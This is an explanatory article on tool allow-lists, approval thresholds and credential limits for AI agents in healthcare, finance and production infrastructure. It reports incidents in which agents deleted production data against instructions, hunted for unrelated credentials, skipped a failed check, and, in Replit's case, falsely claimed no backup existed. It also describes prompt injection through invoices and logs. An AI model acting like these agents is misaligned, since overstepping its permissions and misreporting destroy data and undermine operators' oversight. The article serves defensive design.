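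Delivery to an inbox shouldn't stop the timer, because a doctor may not open the message for hours. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* (Amroze, Field and colleagues, 2019) examines whether these logs could track whether primary care physicians opened inbox alerts and what they did next. A hospital could use its log this way, but an explicit acknowledgment from the doctor is simpler to check.

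| | Coding finished visits | Routing urgent results |
|---|---|---|
| May read | Notes for visits in tonight's batch | The urgent result, the patient's care team and location, the on-call list |
| May change or send | Draft codes | The result, to clinicians on the care team or on-call list; a page to the duty doctor |
| Has no tool for | Patient search, email, claim submission | Full records, treatment orders, outside email |
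| After a refusal | The visit waits for a coder | The agent pages the duty doctor at once |
| If nobody responds | The visit stays in the queue until the next working day | Separate software pages the duty doctor after 10 minutes and alerts the technician after 15 |

The agent's paging tool should have an allow rule with no approval step. An injected instruction could cause the agent to wake a doctor for nothing, but this is a small harm compared with a missed result. Frequent false pages would be more serious because doctors might start ignoring pages, so the paging software should combine repeated pages about the same result.

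The hospital can reduce the problem further by using the agent less. When a result is clearly dangerous and the patient's doctor is on duty, a fixed rule can send it straight to the doctor without using the agent. The agent is useful for the remaining results, such as those for a patient who has just changed wards. The timer should run from the start for these results.

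## When is it worth its cost for payments, ledgers and trades?

A company can often correct a wrong payment or accounting entry, but it can seldom undo all the effects. Suppose a payments company credits Northgate Services with $8,400 that belongs to Northgate Supplies. Services uses the money to pay a contractor. That night, the payments company sends its bank a report that includes the wrong figure. The next day, an accountant corrects the ledger with a reversing entry. But the contractor still has the money, the bank still has the wrong report, and Supplies may have missed a payment it owed.

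Accountants reverse a wrong entry instead of deleting it, so the record keeps both. Each entry also needs an author who can explain it. A ledger can record an agent as the source of an entry, but a named person has to be responsible for what the agent posts.

### What the binding rules require

PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, applies to organizations that handle payment card data. Card companies and banks require it by contract, though it isn't a law. The title of WithPCI's *7.3.3 The access control system(s) is set to "deny all" by default* is the full text of one requirement. Assessors check it by examining the vendor's documentation and the system's settings, so an instruction in an agent's prompt wouldn't pass. WithPCI's *7.3 Access to system components and data is managed* includes a related requirement on the permissions of "individuals, applications, and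 systems", which is broad enough to include an agent.

An organization may meet a PCI DSS requirement in its own way if it achieves the stated objective. AWS's *PCI DSS Security Maturity Model* notes that doing so requires a targeted risk analysis. But the objective of requirement 7.3.3 is that access is "prohibited unless expressly permitted", so an alternative control would be much the same as the standard one.

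PCI DSS requires deny-by-default for access to card data, but not necessarily a tool allow-list. A company could instead restrict the agent's database account. A gateway that decides which card-data tools the agent may call is probably an access control system too. If so, a gateway that starts with an "Allow all" rule, as SecureAuth's does for new customers, would not comply until someone removed the rule.

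Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, legally binds brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or similar system, or that let customers do so. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires a firm to allow access only to people and accounts it has approved in advance. The firm's controls must also reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unsuitable price or size, or appear to be duplicates.

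The rule thus requires an allow-list of who may trade and limits on their orders, but it does not mention tools. A broker could comply even if its trading agent also had tools for email and file storage. The firm must keep the financial limits under its direct and exclusive control, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page from the body that oversees US brokerage firms, criticizes firms that let a trading venue set their limits. A broker that simply accepted an agent vendor's default limits would invite the same criticism.

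Separation of duties means that no one person can both start and complete a transaction. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of US public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. The section doesn't specify separation of duties, but companies commonly rely on it and auditors often test it. The section also permits a tool allow-list without specifying one.

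Rule 15c3-4, which covers dealers in privately negotiated derivatives, is more explicit than 15c3-5. The people who manage risk must be independent of the trading units or senior to them. The dealer must also have procedures that authorize "specified employees" to make particular types of transactions and that set any limits on the amounts. An agent isn't an employee, so on a cautious reading, a named employee has to authorize each deal an agent prepares.

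In an allow-list, separation of duties means not giving certain combinations of tools to the same agent. An agent with both `add_supplier` and `pay_supplier` could invent a supplier and pay it. Dividing the tools between two agents helps, but less than dividing the work between two people. If both agents run on the same model and read the same forged invoice, they may well both accept it as real.

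### What supervisors say about agents

So far, supervisors have published more guidance and proposals on agents than rules. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists among the risks agents that act without human approval, exceed their user's authority or leave a trail that is hard to audit. It suggests firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to involve a person, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI* points out that the FINRA report creates no new rules, although FINRA's examiners will look at how firms manage AI.

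FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. Rule 3110, for example, requires a supervisory system reasonably designed for the firm's business. A broker whose agent places an improper order can't claim an exemption on the grounds that no rule is specific to agents. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* describes a later post in which a senior FINRA official asked firms how they were approaching the technology.

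The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has gone further. Its draft guidelines, announced in *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), expressly covered agents. It issued the final version on October 7, 2026. Institutions should meet some of the expectations from October 2027 and the rest by October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

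MAS presents the guidelines as supervisory expectations, although The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* calls parts of them rules. Institutions should keep an inventory of their AI systems and the people accountable for them, and consider each system's autonomy when assessing risk. They choose controls in proportion to the risk, so they may use a tool allow-list. MAS plans to consult firms in 2027 on what further guidance about agents would be useful.

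In July 2026, MAS and a group of financial firms published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a separate proposal that comes much closer to deny-by-default. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), SAFR places a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution. No action goes ahead until the agent has declared it and the checkpoint has authorized and assessed it. Baker McKenzie also stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

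SAFR is based on the premise that agents work faster than people can practically intervene, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. This favors limits that software can check over human approval of every action. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* reports that participants have tried the approach with agents that make routine payments within preset limits, but it gives no figures for how often the checkpoint stopped a legitimate payment.

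### Reconciling two ledgers before a cut-off

Each afternoon, the payments company compares its ledger with its bank's. The bank's file arrives at 4 p.m., and staff have to post any corrections by 6 p.m. for them to count in that day's settlement, when the company and its bank exchange the money they owe. Ordinary code matches 39,940 of the day's 40,000 entries, and an agent investigates the other 60.

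The agent needs `read_company_ledger`, `read_bank_ledger` and `propose_correction`, but no tool for posting corrections. `propose_correction` writes each proposal to a separate list, with the two accounts, the amount and the entries that support the change. After the required people approve a proposal, ordinary software posts the correction using logins the agent can't use, but only if the proposal hasn't changed since it was approved.

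By 4:30, the agent has proposed all 60 corrections. Mei and Omar, the two accountants on duty, each take two minutes to review a correction. They can divide the list if each correction needs one approval, but both have to read all 60 if each needs two.

| Approvals required | Reviews finished | Corrections that miss the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| One for each correction | 5:30 p.m. | 0 |
| Two for each correction | 6:30 p.m. | 15 |
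| Two above $10,000, one for the rest | 5:42 p.m. | 0 |

The last row assumes that 12 of the 60 are above $10,000.

Suppose 3 of the 60 proposals are wrong, and each accountant independently misses one wrong proposal in five. An average of 0.6 wrong corrections a day reach the ledger with one approval, and 0.12 with two. The second approval prevents about one wrong correction every two days. It also prevents a dishonest accountant from approving a false correction alone.

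A second approver is much less useful when both people make the same mistake for the same reason. If the agent wrongly reports that the bank has confirmed an account, and both accountants read only the agent's explanation, they will both approve. The review screen should therefore show the two ledger entries first. Reviewers also tire, as the studies of approval prompts found, and they have another reason to hurry when the cut-off is 15 minutes away.

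If Omar is ill and nobody replaces him, no correction can get two approvals, however early the agent finishes. The hospital's scan request had the same problem on a night when only Ana was working.

### Late settlement against a wrong posting

Holding back $8,400 for a day costs about $1.15 in interest at 5% a year. Suppose fees and staff time bring the cost of each late correction to $25. Requiring two approvals for everything makes 15 corrections late, which costs $375 a day, and takes two more hours of the accountants' time, which costs another $100. Since it prevents 0.48 wrong postings a day, it pays for itself if the average wrong posting costs more than:

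($375 + $100) / 0.48 ≈ $990

These figures are invented, but the calculation shows which figures a company would need to find out. If an accountant can reverse a wrong posting the next morning for $50 of staff time, requiring two approvals for every correction costs more than it saves. If the customer can withdraw $8,400 before the reversal, the approvals may be worth their cost. A company should therefore consider both the size of the correction and whether money can leave before anyone notices the error. It might require two approvals for any correction that increases a balance the customer can withdraw, and one for a transfer between its own accounts.

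The accountants should start with the largest corrections, so that the smallest are left if time runs out. At 6 p.m., the company settles the matching entries and carries the rest into the next day, with someone assigned to each.

Occasionally, paying late costs more than paying the wrong amount. Suppose a trading firm has to send $200,000 in extra collateral to its clearing house, which guarantees its trades, by 5 p.m. If it misses the deadline, the clearing house may close the firm's positions at a loss. If it sends $20,000 too much, it can probably get the excess back. The firm could reasonably let an agent make this payment without approval, provided the agent can pay only the clearing house's account and can't send more than $250,000 a day.

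### Limits on amount, counterparty, count and time

A tool's name doesn't distinguish that payment from a dangerous one. A grant for `pay_supplier` could cover a $40 invoice for paper or a transfer of the company's whole balance to a stranger. Suppose the account holds $3 million and the agent normally pays about 80 invoices a day. The company adds limits one at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

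| Limit added | Most the agent could send in a day |
|---|---|
| None | $3 million, to anyone |
| $5,000 per payment | $3 million, in 600 payments |
| 100 payments a day | $500,000, to anyone |
| Approved suppliers only, with $10,000 a day for each | $500,000, but no more than $10,000 to one supplier |
| $150,000 a day in total | $150,000, but no more than $10,000 to one supplier |

As with the insurer's $500 rule, the limit per payment doesn't protect the balance on its own. The limits on counterparties, the people or firms on the other side of a transaction, do the most to prevent theft, because an outsider who puts an instruction in an invoice can't send the money to a new account. This works only if the agent can't edit the supplier list or its bank details.

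Limiting the hours when an agent can make payments makes it more likely that somebody will notice a mistake while the bank can still stop the payment. If the agent may pay only between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. on working days, a nightly job can prepare the payments but can't send them until morning.

Thresholds can also encourage splitting. In the reconciliation job, three $9,000 corrections would avoid the second approval that one $27,000 correction requires, so the threshold should apply to each account's daily total.

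The company has to keep these totals across all its agents. Ten agents with separate limits of $150,000 could together send $1.5 million. In trading, FINRA criticizes firms that rely on several stand-alone controls without considering the total. The software should also reserve each amount before it sends the payment. Otherwise, two agents that check at the same moment could each find $5,000 left and both spend it.

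Tight limits cause false refusals on busy days. If 140 invoices are due at the end of a month, a limit of 100 payments leaves 40 unpaid. One practice FINRA considers effective is a procedure for requesting, approving and documenting a temporary increase, then restoring the original limit. The manager could check the list of invoices, approve 140 payments for that day, and leave the other limits alone.

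FINRA also distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order, from soft blocks, which hold it for review and so are in effect ask rules. The employee who releases a held order records why, and a supervisor separately reviews the reasons. The supervisor's review can happen after the trade, so it doesn't have to create a second queue before the cut-off. Omar could likewise check Mei's single approvals the next morning, as long as the money can't leave overnight.

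Refusing a trade can also cost a firm money. If the firm needs to sell shares quickly to reduce its risk, a size limit that rejects the order leaves it holding them while the price falls. But removing the limit would expose other traders to a mistaken order that could move the market. A better arrangement is to keep the limit and have a trader on duty who can split the order or request a temporary increase. Having a person approve every order would be too slow for an agent that trades throughout the day, but software can check price, size and total exposure each time.

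### Gusto's reason for dropping prompts

The experience of Gusto, a US payroll company, is evidence against asking people to approve every tool call. Anthropic reports that Gusto adopted Claude Code's auto mode because permission fatigue was leading engineers to bypass the checks completely. By Gusto's own analysis, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 contained a call that auto mode denied. Anthropic takes this as evidence that auto mode's classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure doesn't show how many denials were correct or how many harmful calls got through.

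This is another vendor's account, and it concerns engineering work rather than payroll. One of the unattended jobs Vorwerck describes compiles daily notes from GitHub, Slack and the project tracker Jira. A mistake in those notes is much easier to fix than a payment to the wrong employee.

Gusto also kept some of the restrictions that auto mode might seem to replace. Its agents connect to outside tools through a proxy that limits what they can do before auto mode reviews a call. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer there, told Vorwerck that "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." He switches out of auto mode for production systems and for requests that change data through live services, and checks each tool call by hand.

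A payroll run repeats nearly the same steps each time, like the hospital's nightly jobs, so a short tool list suits it. A payroll company could use auto mode for its programmers and still give its payroll agent only tools for reading hours, calculating wages and proposing payments. Late wages can leave employees unable to pay their rent, so the agent should finish at least a day before payday. A manager would then have time to check payments to any employee whose pay had changed sharply or whose bank account was new.

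## When is it worth its cost for production infrastructure?

Production infrastructure means the servers, databases and networks that run a live service. Gusto's engineer still checks each tool call there by hand. One possible reason is the risk of data loss. In two incidents, an agent deleted live data that nobody had asked it to touch.

### Replit, July 2025

Nine days into Jason Lemkin's project to build an app with Replit, a service that writes and runs software from plain-language instructions, Replit's agent deleted the app's production database. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for business-software companies, had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order in eleven warnings in capital letters. By SaaStr's account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

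The agent could reach live data because Replit at the time used the same database for previews, testing and production. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin's screenshots show the command `npm run db:push`. This runs a project script that usually changes the database's structure to match the code. If the code no longer includes a table, the script can delete that table and its contents. Prisma, which makes database tools, attributes most data loss caused by agents to a few commands that alter a database's structure.

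The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty. That explanation is weak evidence, because it also wrongly told Lemkin that no backup existed. He got the data back. According to heise online, the app was a demonstration but the deleted data was real, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

An allow-list without `db:push` would have blocked the command. But developers use such commands constantly while building an app, so Lemkin might well have allowed it for testing. With only one database, that permission would have covered the live data too. Replit's main remedy was therefore to put test and live data in separate databases. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025).

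### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described an incident at the company in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On April 24, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the service used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and deleted a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the hosting company Railway to fix it.

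To do this, the agent needed an API token, which works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent used `curl` to send Railway a `volumeDelete` request, and within nine seconds the volume that held the production database was deleted.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the staff had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. Railway later recovered that data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

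The project's instructions prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Afterward, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation isn't a record of what led it to make the call, although Crane calls this one a confession.

| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Access the agent had | The app's only database | A shell and a token for the whole Railway account |
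| Damaging call | `npm run db:push` | `volumeDelete`, sent with `curl` |
| When a tool list would have stopped it | If it left out the command | If it allowed neither a general shell nor `curl` |
| When a tool list would have failed | If it allowed the command for testing | If it left out only Railway's own deletion tool |
| Underlying fault | Testing and live use shared a database | A broad credential in a file the agent could read |

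### Matching credentials and network limits to the list

Suppose PocketOS had connected the agent to Railway through a tool server and granted `read_logs` and `restart_service` but not `delete_volume`. The deletion would still have gone through, because the agent also had a shell and a token, and Railway checks the token, not PocketOS's allow-list.

The token should therefore permit no more than the tools do. Crane and Railway disagree about whether this was possible. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but admits that the token-creation page didn't make the choice obvious. Those limits restrict where a token works, so a token for managing domains in the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume, unless Railway also restricted its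 operations.

It's safer to keep the token on the tool server, where the agent can't read it, and have the server add it to each permitted request. A network rule can then block the agent's machine from contacting Railway except through that server, which would also stop requests made with a token the agent found elsewhere. The block has to cover Railway's whole API, because staging and production requests go to the same web address.

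Railway now offers a tool server that uses short-lived tokens and doesn't leave them on the user's disk. Abdelwahab writes that its predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that is true only of calls that pass through the server. An agent that also has a shell and an old token in a configuration file can bypass the server. Before granting the tools, an operator can test for this by opening the agent's shell, gathering every credential it can reach, and trying the forbidden actions against a test account.

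### Near misses at Anthropic

Anthropic describes another agent that, like Cursor's, went looking for a credential. In this example, adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, the agent hit a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. In another example, an agent retried a deployment that had failed a preliminary check, using an option that skipped the check. The log also includes attempts to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes these cases to agents overeager to finish the user's task, with no attacker involved.

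Anthropic later described two larger actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the other case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account.

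Anthropic chose these examples to promote auto mode, and it doesn't say how many comparable actions got through. The examples are better evidence that agents attempt such actions than that a classifier will stop them. Because auto mode doesn't catch every dangerous action, the company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

A list of tool names wouldn't have handled the mass kill well either. Engineers need to stop their own jobs, so `stop_process` would probably be on the list. The grant would have to limit the agent to jobs its user had started, and perhaps to ten pods at a time. The billing request is easier to handle, because an agent that can assign only a read-only billing role can't assign an administrator role by mistake.

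### Irreversible changes, shared systems and backups

The case for restricting deletions is stronger than the case for restricting restarts, because the operator may be unable to undo a deletion. Software can make deletions reversible for a time. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has delayed deletions through its API by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If an agent deleted a rarely used archive at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the delay would run out on Sunday, before anyone was back at work. Replit allows seven days to recover a deleted production database.

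Shared infrastructure matters because one call can harm people who have no connection with the task. PocketOS's agent was working in staging, but its call affected rental companies and the travelers at their counters. The mass kill could have stopped other people's training jobs. If an agent wrecks a temporary server that only one developer uses, that developer loses an afternoon. A strict allow-list is hard to justify there, particularly if the server contains no credentials for other systems.

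Backups protect the data only if the agent can't delete them too. According to Abdelwahab, deleting the volume through Railway's API cascaded to its backups and made them look unavailable. Railway also keeps offsite copies in case it loses a data center, but Crane couldn't restore from those himself. An operator should check whether any credential the agent can reach allows it to delete both the data and the backups. If one does, a long allow-list is very risky, however often the backups run.

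### Separating the proposal from the change

Many teams let an agent read the state of production and propose a change, while separate software applies it after review. The payments company in the previous section did this with ledger corrections. For infrastructure, the usual steps are:

1. The agent reads logs, settings and the list of running services, using an account that can't change them.
2. It writes the proposed change as an edit to a configuration file.
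3. Ordinary software works out what the edit would create, alter or delete.
4. A person reviews that result and approves it.
5. A deployment pipeline, which has its own credentials, applies exactly the approved version.

Replit now works in much this way. Its agent can't modify the production database that Replit manages, and it reads production data through a read replica, a copy that accepts no changes. The agent can change the structure of the development database. When the user publishes the app, Replit flags changes that might remove data and applies them to production only after approval. The user can first try the app on a temporary copy of production that already includes the changes.

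Approval can still go wrong. If someone renames a table and doesn't confirm the rename when Replit asks, the publishing process drops the table's data. At PocketOS, a proposal reading "delete staging volume 3d2c42fb" would have passed the agent's mistake on to the reviewer. The pipeline should look up the volume itself and show its name, the services that use it and the time of the last write, so that the reviewer can see that the deletion would destroy a live database.

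The agent must not be able to approve its own proposals or edit the pipeline's rules, for the same reason that it must not be able to change its own grants.

### Official and professional guidance in 2026

The SANS and AWS guidance, written by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of SANS with three AWS specialists, ranks default-deny at the tool call highly. According to Help Net Security, this is because the check still works when the model misbehaves, when someone has injected instructions, and during the first 30 days or more while a monitoring system learns what normal activity looks like. Under the guidance, high-impact actions go to a person however confident the agent is, while low-impact actions can run unattended when confidence is high.

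AWS sells a policy engine that does this, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The two incidents support the advice, but at PocketOS the check would have had to evaluate what the `curl` command would do, since a rule that merely allowed the shell would have let it through. The guidance does recommend judging each tool call by what it touches and what happens if it goes wrong.

In May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC and partners, 2026), advises organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. It recommends an approved list of tools and versions, regular checks that they remain secure, and separate roles for agents that read and agents that act. It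 also says agents should stop and escalate to a person when a situation is uncertain, and shouldn't be able to change their own privileges.

The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which, read literally, would exclude most production work. A sensible reading is that agents may help with production systems while people and ordinary software keep control of changes that could do serious harm. The same document describes how to approve high-stakes actions, with agreement from several agents and then a person, and this procedure would be unnecessary if agents never attempted such actions.

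### When refusing prolongs an outage

Suppose a concert-ticket site releases new software at 2 a.m. and customers can no longer pay. The site loses $500 a minute. An agent identifies the faulty release by 2:04 and could restore the previous version by 2:06. If the allow-list blocks the rollback until the on-call engineer approves it, she has to wake up, log in and read the evidence, which takes another 12 minutes. She then approves the same rollback the agent would have made, and the delay costs the site $6,000.

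Adding a tool can also make the agent act wrongly at 2 a.m., so the operator needs to compare the two costs. It's worth granting an action in advance if:

(1 − q) · L · d > q · H

L is the loss per minute, d is the delay in minutes that approval adds, q is the chance that the agent's action is wrong, and H is the extra harm a wrong action does. Suppose the agent gets the rollback wrong 10% of the time and each mistake costs $4,000. The expected saving is $5,400 and the expected harm is $400, so the site should grant the tool.

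Suppose a full disk causes the outage, and the agent wants to delete an old volume to make room. If it deleted the wrong volume, the site might lose $2 million of bookings. If the agent were wrong only 1% of the time, the expected harm would be $20,000, against a saving of $5,940. Advance permission would make sense only if the agent were wrong less than once in about 330 attempts, and few teams could measure an error rate that low.

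These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that the engineer catches every mistake. If she would approve most of what she sees at 2 a.m., the formula overstates the value of her review. That strengthens the case for granting the rollback in advance. For the volume, it's a reason to require a delay or a second copy of the data as well as her approval.

Having a model review tool calls may not remove the delay. Auto mode's default rules, as Anthropic described them in March 2026, blocked production deployments that skip review, and the model could classify a rollback to an earlier release as one of these. With a narrow allow rule for the rollback, it is already permitted when an outage starts.

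### An agent for the first ten minutes

The ticket site could give its outage agent read access to logs and measurements, a tool for paging the engineer, and four actions.

| Action | Limit | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Restart one copy of the site | One of eight copies at a time, three restarts an hour | The copy rejoins on its own, but requests in progress are lost |
| Roll back a release | Previous version only, once per outage | Install the newer version again |
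| Add copies of the site | Up to eight more, for two hours | Remove them |
| Turn off an optional feature | Only features on a fixed list, such as recommendations | Turn the feature back on |

None of these actions is fully reversible. A restart erases the server's memory, which investigators may need if the outage began with an attack, so the tool should save a copy first. Rolling back is unsafe if the new release changed the database's structure, because the older code may not be able to read the data. The tool should check for such changes and block the rollback if it finds any. A rollback can also bring back a security flaw that the new release fixed.

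An attacker might exploit that through the logs, which often contain text from outside, such as the name a customer typed into a form. That text could instruct the agent to roll back. The site can forbid certain old versions. With the limits in the table, most other injected instructions would cause a needless restart or a larger hosting bill.

The agent's goal also needs to be set carefully. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to maximize uptime and disables security updates because they cause reboots. The ticket site's agent couldn't do this because it would have no tool for changing updates, monitoring or access rules.

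The agent should page the engineer when it starts work rather than waiting until it runs out of options. By the time she logs in, the rollback may have worked. If it hasn't, she has a record of what the agent tried and can take actions unavailable to the agent, such as moving the database to another data center. The site can stop the agent automatically after three unsuccessful actions. ASD (2026) likewise mentions live monitoring and a way to interrupt or halt an agent in its later advice on agents in cyber defense.

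The permission check has to keep working during an outage. If it runs on the servers that have failed, a deny-by-default system will refuse every call just when the agent is needed. The site should run the check on separate infrastructure and give engineers emergency access that doesn't depend on the check.

### A nightly patching job

Suppose the same company has 600 servers and installs security patches every night. The job is predictable, and a failure on most servers can wait until morning, so it may barely need an agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, and ordinary software can install a patch, restart a server and check that it works. An agent could read the patch notes, propose the order and investigate failures.

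The agencies describe a scenario in which a malicious insider asks a patching agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has broad write access to every device's files. If its only tool for making changes had been `install_patch`, limited to patches on an approved list, it could have installed the patch but not altered the logs. The logs should also be stored where the agent can't write to them, in case someone later grants it a broader tool.

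| | Outage agent | Patching job |
|---|---|---|
| What it may do alone | Four limited actions on one site | Read patch notes and propose a schedule |
| Who applies other changes | The engineer on call | A deployment pipeline, after approval that afternoon |
| If a grant is missing | The agent pages the engineer | The server goes into an exception queue |
| Cost of waiting | $500 a minute | Usually one more night without the patch |
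| Never granted | Deleting data, changing backups or access rules | The same, plus writing to logs |

The pipeline could patch 6 servers first, then 60, then the remaining 534, and stop if any of the first six fails its health check. A patch that broke every server would then take down six instead of 600. This protects the company from faulty patches that a correctly configured allow-list would still permit.

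Suppose 12 of 600 servers moved to a new cloud account last week and nobody updated the pipeline's credential. The pipeline patches the other 588, but the cloud provider denies it access to those 12. An engineer patches them in the morning, which takes an hour at five minutes each. Keeping the credential narrow is worth that hour. But if attackers are already using the flaw that the patch fixes, the servers shouldn't wait until morning. The pipeline should page the engineer that night so she can block outside traffic to the 12 servers until she has patched them.
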